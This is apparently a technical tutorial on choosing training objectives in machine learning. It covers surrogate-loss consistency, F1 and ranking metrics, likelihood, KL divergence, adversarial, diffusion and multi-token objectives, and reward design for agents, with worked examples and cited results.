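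Inputs with a 60% chance of the label +1 account for the difference. A model that labels them −1 is wrong 60% of the time instead of 40%, an excess error of 0.2. Under the exponential loss, the best score for these inputs gives an average loss of 2√(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.98, and a score just below zero gives 1.00, so the mistake adds only 0.02 to the surrogate. Under the hinge loss, the best score gives an average loss of 0.8, and the same mistake adds 0.2. No tighter bound of this form holds for every source of data, but Bartlett and colleagues derive better bounds for data in which few inputs have a chance near one half of being labelled +1.

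These figures seem to favour the hinge loss, but its kink makes it harder to minimise. After T steps of training, the standard guarantee for a convex loss with kinks is an excess of order 1/√T, compared with 1/T for a smooth one. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) sets out this trade-off. The error bound for the usual smooth losses involves the square root of the excess, so both error guarantees are of order 1/√T.

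Mohri and Zhong's loss avoids the trade-off. It is a straight line of slope −1 for margins between −1 and 1, joined to smooth curves on either side. In one version the straight part is 2 − m. For the 60% inputs, a score of 0 then gives an average loss of 2 and a score of 1 gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, so labelling them wrongly adds at least 0.2, as it does under the hinge loss. This is consistent with the proof in Zhong (2025), *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, that smooth margin losses in general have square-root bounds, because the new loss has no curvature at zero.

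The practical gains are less clear-cut than the theorem. On CIFAR-10 images with deliberately corrupted labels, the new loss did 2.6% better than log loss. In a test of labelling words by part of speech, it reached the target accuracy about 17 times faster than a standard method. The speedup comes from estimating the loss on a random sample of labels, and Mohri and Zhong had enlarged the set of labels to 4,000 to show how slow the standard method is.

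### More than two labels

When there are several labels, a model usually gives each one a score and picks the highest. Crammer and Singer extended the hinge loss to this case in 2001:

loss = max(0, 1 − score of the right label + highest other score).

It is zero once the right label leads by at least 1. Suppose an input has three possible labels with chances 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the model gives the first label a lead of t, between 0 and 1, over the other two. The expected loss is

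0.4(1 − t) + 0.6(1 + t) = 1 + 0.2t,

which is lowest at t = 0. No other set of scores does better, so the loss is lowest when all three labels tie. If the model then happens to pick the second label, it is wrong 70% of the time instead of 60%. The fault disappears when one label has a majority. With a chance of 0.6 for the first label, the expected loss is 1 − 0.2t and the model learns to prefer it.

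Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, found that many natural-looking extensions of consistent two-label methods to several labels are not consistent. The log loss for several labels, which most neural-network classifiers use, is consistent because its expected value is lowest when the classifier states the true chance of each label, such as 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for three labels.

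Designers who add other decisions, such as abstaining, also need to check that scores close to the best one lead to the right decision. Khurana, Kimpara and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Conditions for Differentiable Surrogate Losses*, consider a classifier whose loss is 1 for a wrong label and 1/4 for abstaining, so it should abstain whenever neither label has a probability above 3/4. Suppose the surrogate is (1 − m)² + |f(x)| and a score of exactly zero means "abstain". The best score is then zero for precisely the inputs on which the classifier should abstain. But training only gets close to the best score, and a score of 0.001 means "+1", so the classifier would almost never abstain.

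Smoothing the kink at zero repairs this surrogate. More generally, Khurana and colleagues proved that a convex, differentiable surrogate loss on a single score works if the best scores lead to the best decisions. When the model outputs two or more numbers, a surrogate can meet this condition and still fail. It is then sufficient that any two sets of outcome probabilities that share a best output also have the same best decisions. Both results assume that the loss for each outcome reaches its minimum at some finite score, which excludes the logistic and exponential losses.

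### When the model class is too small

Consistency assumes a model flexible enough to give every input its own best score. With a smaller class of models, minimising a consistent surrogate can produce a very bad model. For example, suppose a model's score is w·x and there are ten examples, all labelled +1. Nine have x = 1, and the tenth, perhaps because of a typing error, has x = −20. Any positive w classifies the first nine correctly, while any negative w classifies only the tenth correctly.

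| w | Average hinge loss | Errors out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.055 | 1 |
| −0.05 | **0.945** | 9 |

The hinge loss is lowest at w = −0.05, where the model is wrong on 90% of the examples. Changing to another convex consistent loss φ doesn't help. The slope of the average loss at w = 0 is φ′(0) × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20), or −1.1·φ′(0). This slope is positive because φ′(0) is negative for every such loss, so the minimum is always at a negative w.

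Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, found a similar effect without any bad data. They generated examples with 100 features and ten labels that some linear model could classify perfectly, and trained linear models on 10,000 of them. Some models were trained with a consistent surrogate, a sum of logistic losses that treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question, and others with the inconsistent Crammer–Singer loss. Over five repetitions, the models trained with the consistent loss averaged 87.5% accuracy on new examples, compared with 94.4% for those trained with the inconsistent one.

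Long and Servedio's explanation is that the logistic sum keeps pushing down the score of every wrong label, even when the right label is already ahead. In these data several labels had similar weights, so a good linear model had to give high scores to some wrong labels too. The Crammer–Singer loss allows this because it depends only on how far the right label is ahead. They also constructed a source of eight points, each with its own label, on which the linear model that minimises the logistic sum gets the four rarer points wrong. Those four points each have a probability of 0.05, so the error rate is at least 20%, although a linear model with no errors exists.

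They proved that the Crammer–Singer loss avoids this problem whenever the class of models contains a perfect model and allows its scores to be multiplied by any constant. Multiplying a perfect model's scores by a large number brings the loss close to zero, which means there are almost no errors. The same reasoning applies to the usual log loss for several labels, because it also depends on the differences between scores. The problem therefore comes from the separate yes-or-no questions, not from logistic losses in general.

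*H-consistency bounds* extend the bound of Bartlett and colleagues to the model class that a designer actually uses, which the theory calls H. In the form that Zhong and Mohri use, they read

(error − lowest error in H) + gap for the error ≤ Γ[(loss − lowest loss in H) + gap for the loss],

where Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0. For the hinge loss and a class that can give any single input any score, Γ(t) = t. Each *gap* is the amount by which the best single model in H falls short of a choice made afresh for each input. In the ten-example case, a fresh choice of w for each input would bring both the errors and the hinge loss to zero. The gaps are therefore 0.1 and 0.945, and for w = −0.05 the bound becomes

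(0.9 − 0.1) + 0.1 ≤ 0 + 0.945.

The bound holds, but it guarantees only that the error rate is at most 94.5%. The surrogate has no excess left, and all the remaining error comes from the gap. H-consistency bounds therefore can't make up for a model class that is too small, but they do separate the error that more training can fix from the error it can't. The gap for the loss usually can't be calculated, but it is never larger than the lowest loss that any model in the class achieves, so this kind of failure is limited when training can bring the surrogate close to zero.

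### Targets that are not averages: F1

The error rate is an average over single examples. *F1*, a common measure for finding rare cases, is not:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (cases flagged + real cases).

Two hypothetical clinics use the same model to flag patients for a disease. The first has 10 patients with an 80% chance of the disease and 40 with a 30% chance. The second has 40 patients in each group. All other patients are healthy. With expected counts, the first clinic has 8 + 12 = 20 real cases, and flagging only the 80% group gives an F1 score of 2 × 8 / (10 + 20) = 0.53.

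| | Flag the 80% group only | Flag both groups |
|---|---|---|
| First clinic | 0.53 | **0.57** |
| Second clinic | **0.76** | 0.71 |

Whether to flag a patient with a 30% chance depends on who else is in the clinic, so no fixed penalty on single patients can produce the right decision in both clinics. A surrogate for the error count would set the threshold at one half and leave these patients unflagged in both.

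The best threshold is half the highest achievable F1, about 0.29 in the first clinic and 0.38 in the second. This is because flagging one more patient with chance p of being positive adds 2p to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, which raises F1 if p is more than half the current F1. In practice, a designer can train the model with log loss, try many thresholds on held-out data and keep the one with the highest F1. *Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) credits Narasimhan and colleagues with showing in 2014 that methods of this kind are consistent for measures that are not averages.

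### Ranking

Sometimes only the order of the outputs matters, as when staff work down a list of suspicious payments. The *ROC curve* plots the share of real cases caught against the share of other cases flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it, or *AUC*, equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Like the error count, it changes only in jumps. The usual surrogate applies a margin loss to the difference in scores and averages it over all pairs:

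average of φ(f(positive) − f(negative)).

Suppose two positives score 2 and 0.5 and two negatives score 1 and −1. Subtracting each negative's score from each positive's gives differences of 1, 3, −0.5 and 1.5. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. The logistic losses for the pairs are 0.31, 0.05, 0.97 and 0.20, which average 0.38, and the pair in the wrong order contributes well over half of the total.

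Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, proved that the logistic and exponential losses are consistent for AUC when applied to pairs, but the hinge loss is not, even though it passes the slope test for single examples. The average hinge loss for a pair is lowest when the two scores are exactly 1 apart, and three inputs can't all be 1 apart. Suppose three equally common inputs have chances of 40%, 50% and 55% of being positive. With each pair properly weighted, scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 give a total hinge loss of 1.285, while scores of 0, 1 and 1 give 1.26, the lowest possible. Minimising the hinge loss therefore ties the last two inputs, whose chances differ least. They also showed that raising the hinge loss to any power above 1, which smooths its kink, makes it consistent.

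They also proved that the ordinary exponential loss on single examples is consistent for AUC, so in theory pairs are unnecessary. However, Pu and colleagues point out that two items above the threshold can be in the wrong order without affecting accuracy, so even perfect accuracy does not guarantee a correct ranking.

Pu and colleagues also compared AUC with *NDCG*, which gives most credit to the top of a list. Each relevant item at rank r adds 1/log(1 + r) to a total, which is then divided by the total for the ideal order. Both measures have the same ideal order, but they can differ widely on other orders. If the only relevant item is second in a list with 1,000 irrelevant ones, AUC is 0.999 and NDCG is 0.63. They bounded the shortfall on each measure by a multiple of the shortfall on the other. For a fixed number of relevant items in a list of length n, the multiple grows in proportion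 to n when AUC is used to bound NDCG, but only as (log n)² when NDCG is used to bound AUC. A high NDCG is therefore much better evidence of a high AUC than the reverse. These are worst-case rates, and for long lists the first is too loose to predict anything about a particular system.

Their test on MovieLens-1M, a million film ratings, is closer to practice. They trained recommenders with three losses, one computed on single films, one on pairs and one on whole lists, and measured NDCG and recall (the share of relevant films found) in the top ten recommendations.

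| Training loss | AUC | NDCG, top ten | Recall, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss on single films | 0.9047 | 0.2140 | 0.1574 |
| Pairwise loss (BPR) | **0.9212** | 0.2349 | 0.1871 |
| Listwise loss (ListNet) | 0.9207 | **0.2434** | **0.1935** |

The pairwise loss leads on AUC by 0.0005, too little to mean much. The differences at the top of the list are larger and agree with the theory. Log loss on single films came last on all three measures, although in the limit it should produce the same order as the others. The likely reasons are limited data and a limited model, which are also why matching the surrogate to the target can help even when consistency alone gives no reason to prefer one surrogate over another.

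### Choosing a surrogate and noticing when it fails

The following steps use only quantities that a designer can calculate.

1. Write the target measure as a formula. If it is an average over single examples, start with log loss and set the threshold from the costs. If it is a ratio such as F1, use log loss and search for the threshold on held-out data. For an order, compare log loss with a pairwise logistic loss, and add a listwise loss if the top of the list matters most.
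2. Test an unfamiliar surrogate by hand on a single input with awkward chances, such as 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Find the scores with the lowest expected loss, check the decision they lead to, and then check whether slightly different scores lead to the same one.
3. During training, record the surrogate and the target measure on the same held-out data, and keep the version of the model with the best target measure. (Whether a better target measure still serves the goal needs a separate test.)
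4. If the surrogate keeps falling and the target measure stops improving, try the cheapest explanations first. Moving the threshold requires no retraining. If the surrogate is falling on the training data only, the model is overfitting. If a few examples account for most of the loss, as the one with x = −20 did, inspect them for errors. After that, train a larger model with the same loss, and the same model with another loss. If the larger model closes the gap, the model class was too small.

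The average hinge or exponential loss is also an upper limit on the error rate, because both losses are at least 1 on every error. A hinge loss of 0.03 on held-out messages means that the model misfiles at most 3% of them, whatever the model's class. A loss that levels off at 0.945 does not guarantee a low error rate, even if it is the lowest that the model can reach. When two surrogates are compared on the target measure, a small difference may be due to chance. An error rate of 5% on 1,000 held-out messages has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, which is larger than a lead of half a point.

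## Setting an objective for systems that generate text or images

A system that generates text or images, such as a mail program that drafts replies, has no single right output, and the training data contain only a few of the good ones. Designers usually train such a system to assign probabilities to possible outputs, using a loss that falls as the examples in the data receive more probability.

### Predicting the next token

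The standard objective for text is *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the parameters that make the training text as probable as possible. A language model builds the probability of a text from one prediction per token:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ given x₁) · p(x₃ given x₁ and x₂).

Taking −ln of both sides turns the product into a sum, so the penalty for a text is the sum of its tokens' log losses. Predicting each token is a classification problem whose labels are the whole vocabulary.

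Suppose the training data are ten three-token sentences: "bats are blind" six times, "bats are mammals" twice and "owls are birds" twice. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model minimises its average loss by predicting the true frequencies. These are 0.8 for "bats" as the first token, 1 for "are" as the second, and 0.75 for "blind" after "bats are". The model then generates "bats are blind" with probability 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.6, the sentence's share of the data. Its average loss is 0.95 per sentence.

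But bats can see. A model that followed "bats are" with "mammals" 99% of the time and "blind" 1% of the time would be more truthful, but its average loss would be 3.27. Always choosing the first model's most likely token doesn't help either, because it would write "bats are blind" every time. Cleaning the data helps only partly, because next-token training can produce false statements even from error-free text, as a proof discussed later shows.

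Reproducing the data can also make a system less useful than it could be. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems with scrambled number symbols. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The sample solutions worked either forwards or backwards through the operations, with the direction chosen at random for each problem.

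A model trained only on forward solutions solved nearly all problems of the first type and 60–65% of the second. The model trained on the mixture learned both methods but also learned to choose between them at random, and it solved about 80% overall. After further training with a reward for correct answers, it learned which method suits which problem, and its accuracy rose to at least 95%, even on longer problems. It could not have learned this from log loss, because the method used in the sample solutions was unrelated to the problem.

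### The two directions of KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far a distribution q lies from a distribution p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x)).

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. If p is the data and q the model, the average log loss equals KL(p‖q) plus a constant for the unpredictability of the data. In the example this constant is 0.95, so the more truthful model has a KL divergence of 3.27 − 0.95 = 2.32. Maximising likelihood is therefore the same as minimising KL(data‖model), often called the *forward* direction.

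The *reverse* direction, KL(model‖data), averages over the model's outputs instead of over the data. According to *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018), the forward direction favours models that assign high probability where there are many data points, while the reverse direction penalises models that assign high probability where there are none.

A model that can match the data exactly brings both to zero. The choice matters when it can't. Suppose the data form two equal peaks at −3 and +3, each with variance 1, and the model is a single bell curve with mean m and variance v. Its average log loss is

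½ ln(2πv) + average of (x − m)² / (2v).

The best m is the mean of the data, which is 0. The best v is the average squared distance from that mean, which is 1 + 3² = 10, where 1 is the variance within each peak and 3 is the distance from each peak to the centre.

| Bell curve | KL(data‖model) | KL(model‖data) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 10 | **0.46** | 0.94 |
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 8.3 | **0.69** |

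The maximum-likelihood curve is highest at 0, where its density is about 28 times that of the data. A quarter of its samples fall between −1 and 1, compared with 2.3% of the data. Minimising the reverse KL divergence instead fits one peak, and gives a value of 0.69, or −ln 0.5, because that peak holds half the data. *CoDMD* (2026) proves that when components do not overlap, a model that can copy only one of them has a reverse KL divergence of −ln *p*, where *p* is that component's share of the data. The best choice is therefore the largest component, with no direct penalty for leaving out the rest.

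This rule doesn't favour true statements either. If a model could write only one of the three animal sentences, the divergence in the reverse direction would be lowest for "bats are blind", at −ln 0.6 = 0.51.

A model that spreads probability between the peaks of the data distribution can produce a face that blends two people, a smear where either of two sharp edges would have been plausible, or a contract that mixes clauses from two legal systems. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) reports a suggestion that this spreading explains the poor fidelity of images from some models trained by maximum likelihood. A model that settles on one peak produces convincing outputs with too little variety, such as good portraits that all look alike or the same joke every time a user requests one.

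Training with forward KL divergence preserves variety only within the training data. If a designer continues training a model on customer-service conversations alone, the model that scores best on this objective will no longer write poetry. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves this for a simplified model made of separate peaks of probability, where training on only some of the peaks moves all the probability to them.

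The reverse direction is also hard to use in practice, because it requires the probability of each generated output under the data distribution, which nobody knows for photographs. Designers can use it when the target is another model whose probabilities they can calculate. In preference training, for example, a KL penalty keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself.

### Training a generator against a classifier

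Computing a likelihood is difficult for many image models. A designer can easily turn an image into a positive score, but a probability density also requires dividing by the total score of all possible images. *Adversarial training* avoids this by using a second network, a classifier D that estimates the probability that an image x is real. The two networks adjust the same number in opposite directions:

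average of ln D(x) over real images + average of ln(1 − D(x)) over generated images.

Training raises this number by adjusting the classifier and lowers it by adjusting the generator. Apart from the sign, it is the log loss of a yes-or-no classifier, so the best D states the true chance that x is real:

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p is the density of the data and q that of the generator. For the two peaks and the bell curve with variance 10, D is 0.03 at x = 0 and 0.71 at x = 3. The generator can therefore improve its score by producing fewer values near 0 and more near the peaks.

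With the best possible classifier, lowering this number also lowers the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, the average of the KL divergences of p and q from an equal mixture of the two. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) fitted a single bell curve to data with several peaks by minimising this divergence, and found that the curve matched one peak well but ignored other parts of the data. According to the paper, the objective in practical adversarial training can be very different from this divergence. The classifier also changes throughout training, so a falling generator loss may mean a better generator or only a worse classifier.

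After training, the classifier can also be used to measure how far a generator's output is from real data. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) explains that this works because the ratio D/(1 − D) is the likelihood ratio p/q. If a good classifier can't do better than guessing on new examples, it has found no difference between generated and real data.

### Removing noise

*Denoising* starts from a real image x, adds random noise ε of strength σ, and trains a network to estimate the noise:

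loss = average of (estimated noise − ε)², for the noisy input x + σε.

The mean minimises squared loss, so the best estimate is the average noise that could have led to the noisy image. This average equals −σ times the *score*, the slope of the log density of noisy images. Training a network to match this slope is called *score matching*. It does not require computing the total over all possible images, because that total is a constant and does not affect the slope.

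In the two-peak example with σ = 1, a noisy value of 1 probably came from the right-hand peak, and the best estimate of the original is 1.86. A noisy value of 0 is equally likely to have come from either peak, and the best estimate is 0, in the gap where data are rare. Removing all the noise at once can therefore give blurred results. *Diffusion models* instead start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps. A value slightly to the right of 0 moves further right at each step and ends up near the peak at 3.

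Text has no natural equivalent of slightly noisy words, so *masked diffusion* hides tokens instead. It draws a number t between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability t, and trains the model to fill the gaps:

loss = average of (1/t) · Σ over hidden tokens of −ln p(token given the visible tokens).

A diffusion language model may have to predict "bats" in "bats are blind" from the other two tokens, which next-token training never requires. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* that its training loss equals the average log loss when tokens are revealed in random order. This loss is also an upper bound on the text's −ln p under the model.

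### Matching pairs

*Contrastive learning* trains a system to recognise which items belong together, such as photographs and their captions. For a photograph x, its own caption y and the other captions in the batch, a common form is

loss = −ln [ e^s(x, y) / Σ e^s(x, y′) ],

where s is a score from the network and the sum covers all the captions in the batch, including y. If the right caption scores 2 and two wrong ones score 1 and 0, its probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. The best score for a pair is, up to a constant for each photograph, the logarithm of how much more often the pair occurs together than chance would predict.

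Training this way produces a system that compares images with text. This is useful for search or for guiding an image generator, but the system doesn't generate anything itself. What the network learns depends heavily on the wrong captions each image is compared with. If only one photograph in each batch shows a dog, recognising "dog" is enough for a low loss, so training does little to teach the network breeds. A designer who needs finer distinctions can put dogs of different breeds in the same batch.

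Adversarial and contrastive training both use classification to accomplish a different task. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, because the designer already knows which images came from the generator and which caption came with which photograph. After training, the designer keeps the generator or the learned features and usually no longer needs the classifications.

### Predicting several tokens at once

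Next-token prediction is the usual baseline for new text objectives. *Multi-token prediction* adds small networks, called heads, that predict tokens further ahead:

loss = next-token loss + λ · average loss of the K extra heads,

where λ sets the weight of the extra predictions. Supporters argue that this makes training less short-sighted. The heads can also speed up writing by drafting several tokens for the main model to check at once.

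Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, compared models trained to predict several tokens at once with next-token models of the same size, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters. On code, the smallest multi-token models did worse than the next-token models, but the largest solved 12% more problems on one benchmark and 17% more on another. On multiple-choice questions about ordinary text, a 7-billion-parameter model performed the same when trained to predict two tokens and slightly worse when trained to predict four.

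Multi-token prediction is now common, and Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, lists DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. Teoh points out that the usual loss gives a noisy target, because a head that predicts three tokens ahead learns only from the one token that appeared there in the text. Teoh's alternative, Soft-MTP, trains the heads and the main body of the model to match the next-token prediction that the model makes once it has seen the tokens in between. It does this by minimising a forward KL divergence, with that later prediction as the target instead of the data.

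Teoh trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters on 31.5 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on mathematics or code before the last three tests. *Perplexity* in these results is e raised to the average log loss per token, so lower is better.

| 1.2-billion-parameter model | Next token only | Multi-token | Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text | **10.57** | 10.89 | 10.74 |
| Average accuracy, eight benchmarks | 56.8% | 56.8% | **57.3%** |
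| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 47.7% | 48.6% | **49.7%** |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 24.8% | 23.2% | **25.0%** |
| Code (HumanEval), solved within 64 attempts | 39.0% | 40.9% | **43.9%** |

Next-token training achieves the lowest perplexity but not the best task results, so a designer who compared only perplexity would reject both alternatives. The evidence for these alternatives is modest, though. On MATH-500, Soft-MTP solved one more problem out of 500 than next-token training did. All three models saw the same number of tokens, but the extra heads raised the computation per token by about 26%, and a next-token model given the same computation might have caught up.

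### Diffusion language models

Diffusion is attractive for text mainly because it is fast: a model can fill in several tokens at a time. Wang and colleagues cite open models that write about 2.5 times as fast as next-token models of comparable accuracy. An earlier study found that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much training computation as next-token prediction to reach the same likelihood. Wang and colleagues re-examined that figure by training about 1,700 models, with several model sizes at each of five computing budgets.

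| Diffusion model and score | Computation relative to next-token training |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, scored by the upper limit | 17.8 times |
| The same models, scored by exact likelihood | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, redesigned network | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8 tokens, redesigned network | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4 tokens, redesigned network | 3.0 times |

The first reduction comes entirely from the measurement. The upper limit averages over random orders of filling in tokens, which nobody uses, while the exact score follows the order the model actually uses. The later reductions come from changes to the model, which works through blocks of tokens from left to right and uses diffusion only within each block. With one token per block, this would be next-token prediction, so part of the gap closes because the two methods become more alike. Wang and colleagues used a single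 random seed throughout.

Likelihood can be misleading when comparing methods that add different kinds of noise. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared next-token training with masked diffusion, which hides tokens, and *uniform-state diffusion*, which replaces them with random ones and can revise a token more than once. In their scaling tests, to reach the same perplexity as next-token training, masked diffusion needed about 14 times as much computation and uniform-state diffusion about 23 times. They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 2.1 trillion tokens and fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Uniform-state diffusion solved 65.8% of the GSM8K test, next-token prediction 62.9% and masked diffusion 58.8%.

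Uniform-state diffusion led next-token prediction by 2.9 points on the mathematics test, but with 1,319 questions that is only about one and a half standard errors. Before fine-tuning, the next-token model was ahead on all six multiple-choice benchmarks, by 19 points on one set of easy science questions. The mathematics result is a reason to test finished systems on the intended task, but it doesn't show that uniform-state diffusion is the better objective.

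### When the text runs out

Diffusion looked much stronger in experiments that trained repeatedly on a small amount of text. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained billion-parameter models on 96 billion tokens in total, including repeats, but varied the amount of distinct text from 0.5 to 96 billion tokens. With little distinct text, diffusion overtook next-token prediction, and it did about as well with 0.5 billion distinct tokens as next-token prediction did with 1.5 billion. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. One proposed explanation is that masking turns each sentence into many different prediction tasks, which makes the sentence harder to memorise.

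If so, a next-token model might gain as much from ordinary protection against memorising. Ni and colleagues found that adding noise to next-token training helped but did not close the gap with diffusion. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, got a different result when they trained 0.6-billion-parameter models for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. Plain next-token training averaged 46.8% on six benchmarks and diffusion averaged 48.1%. Next-token training with *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, averaged 51.3%.

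That comparison gave the extra protection only to the next-token model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, strengthened both sides with *weight decay*, which keeps parameters small. For 257-million-parameter models and 100 million distinct tokens, these were the losses on new text:

| | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 3.88 | 3.42 |
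| Masked diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion losses are upper bounds, so the small difference in the right-hand column does not show which method is better. Most of diffusion's original lead seems to have come from comparing it with a poorly regularised baseline. Masking still helps, since adding a next-token loss on partly masked text lowered the loss of a well-regularised 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317.

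A designer can borrow from diffusion without giving up next-token prediction. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens. Its loss on new text reached a minimum of 4.015 after 16 passes and then rose. Replacing a few input tokens with random ones, reversing some of the texts and sometimes training the model to predict a later token together lowered the minimum to 3.805. Choosing the target evenly from the next five tokens gave no benefit, but choosing the next token most of the time lowered the minimum to 3.870, even without the other two changes.

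## Writing a reward for a system that acts

A robot's choices affect what it faces next, and their results may come much later, as with the mail program that runs an inbox for a month. The designer therefore has to score whole sequences of actions, usually by giving each step a reward and training the system to make the total large.

### A robot on a grid

Suppose a delivery robot moves around a floor of 5 rows and 9 columns, starting in the top left corner. A small parcel worth 5 is in the bottom left corner, 4 steps away, and a large one worth 10 is in the bottom right corner, 12 steps away. The run ends when the robot reaches either parcel.

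The cell the robot occupies is the *state*, and a move up, down, left or right is an *action*. The reward is 5 or 10 on the step that reaches a parcel and 0 on every other step. The states, actions and rewards, together with the chances of landing in each cell after each move, make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state.

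The total reward of a run is

r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …,

where the *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. If the wheels sometimes slip, the same policy earns different totals on different runs, so reinforcement learning maximises the expected total. Without slipping, the shortest routes earn:

| Discount factor | Small parcel | Large parcel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 × 0.9³ = **3.65** | 10 × 0.9¹¹ = 3.14 |
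| 0.99 | 5 × 0.99³ = 4.85 | 10 × 0.99¹¹ = **8.95** |

The large parcel is 8 steps further away and worth twice as much, so the best route changes at a discount factor γ of about 0.917, where γ⁸ = 1/2. The discount therefore determines which parcel the robot fetches, though engineers often treat it as a technical setting that makes learning more stable. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* separates the discount that defines the task from the one inside the learning algorithm, and recommends leaving the first out of any task that ends. It also suggests converting discounts into time. For a self-driving car that makes ten decisions a second, a reward loses nine tenths of its value in 2.2 seconds at a discount factor of 0.9, in 23 seconds at 0.99 and in nearly 4 minutes at 0.999. At 0.99, a collision one minute ahead has almost no effect on what the car does now.

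Without a discount, the robot on the grid earns the same reward for a parcel however many steps it takes. A penalty per step favours shorter routes, but the designer must choose its size. With a penalty of 0.5, the small parcel, which takes 4 steps, brings 5 − 2 = 3, and the large one, which takes 12, brings 10 − 6 = 4, so the large parcel is the better choice. With a penalty of 1, they bring 1 and −2, so the small parcel is better.

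Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding 1 to every reward may change it, because the robot could then earn 1 per step for as long as it stayed away from both parcels. Knox notes that adding a constant is harmless only when all runs from a given state have the same length.

### Which goals a reward can express

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. To test it, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, first asked what form a designer's wishes might take. They considered three:

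- a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of courses of events, such as "safely reach the goal within thirty steps, or else the halfway point within twenty".

They proved that each form includes tasks that no Markov reward can capture. Their central example has two states and two actions. It can be pictured as a robot that alternates between rooms A and B, whatever it does there, and either mops or dusts on each visit. The designer accepts two policies: mop A and dust B, or dust A and mop B. Any reward gives a policy one amount for its work in A and another for its work in B, so

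(mop A + dust B) + (dust A + mop B) = (mop A + mop B) + (dust A + dust B).

The acceptable policies are on the left and the unacceptable ones on the right. The two sides are equal, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the other two are too. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for a similar reason.

These cases cause trouble because the state leaves out something the designer cares about. If the robot's state also recorded its job in the previous room, a reward of 1 for switching jobs would be enough.

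For a small environment, a designer can find out whether a suitable reward exists. The algorithm of Abel and colleagues for a set of acceptable policies works like this:

1. For each acceptable policy, calculate how often, on average and with discounting, it gets into each situation that could carry a reward.
2. Do the same for each unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
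3. A policy's expected total is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so it is linear in the unknown rewards. Have a linear-programming solver look for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same total and every neighbouring policy a total at least ε lower, with ε as large as possible.
4. If the largest ε is above zero, the solver has found a suitable reward. If not, none exists.

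The algorithm's running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Abel and colleagues ran it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, in environments with a handful of states and actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

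The algorithm needs an exact model of the environment and a list of acceptable policies. Even the 45-cell grid has about 10²⁷ policies, and a designer who can already write down the good ones has little need for a learning machine. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) similarly objects that defining goals as behaviour leaves the machine nothing to work out, and starts from preferences between outcomes instead.

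### When a reward must exist

Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, represents a designer's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms. The preferences are over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories.

1. *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
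2. *Transitivity*: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. *Independence*: a designer who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
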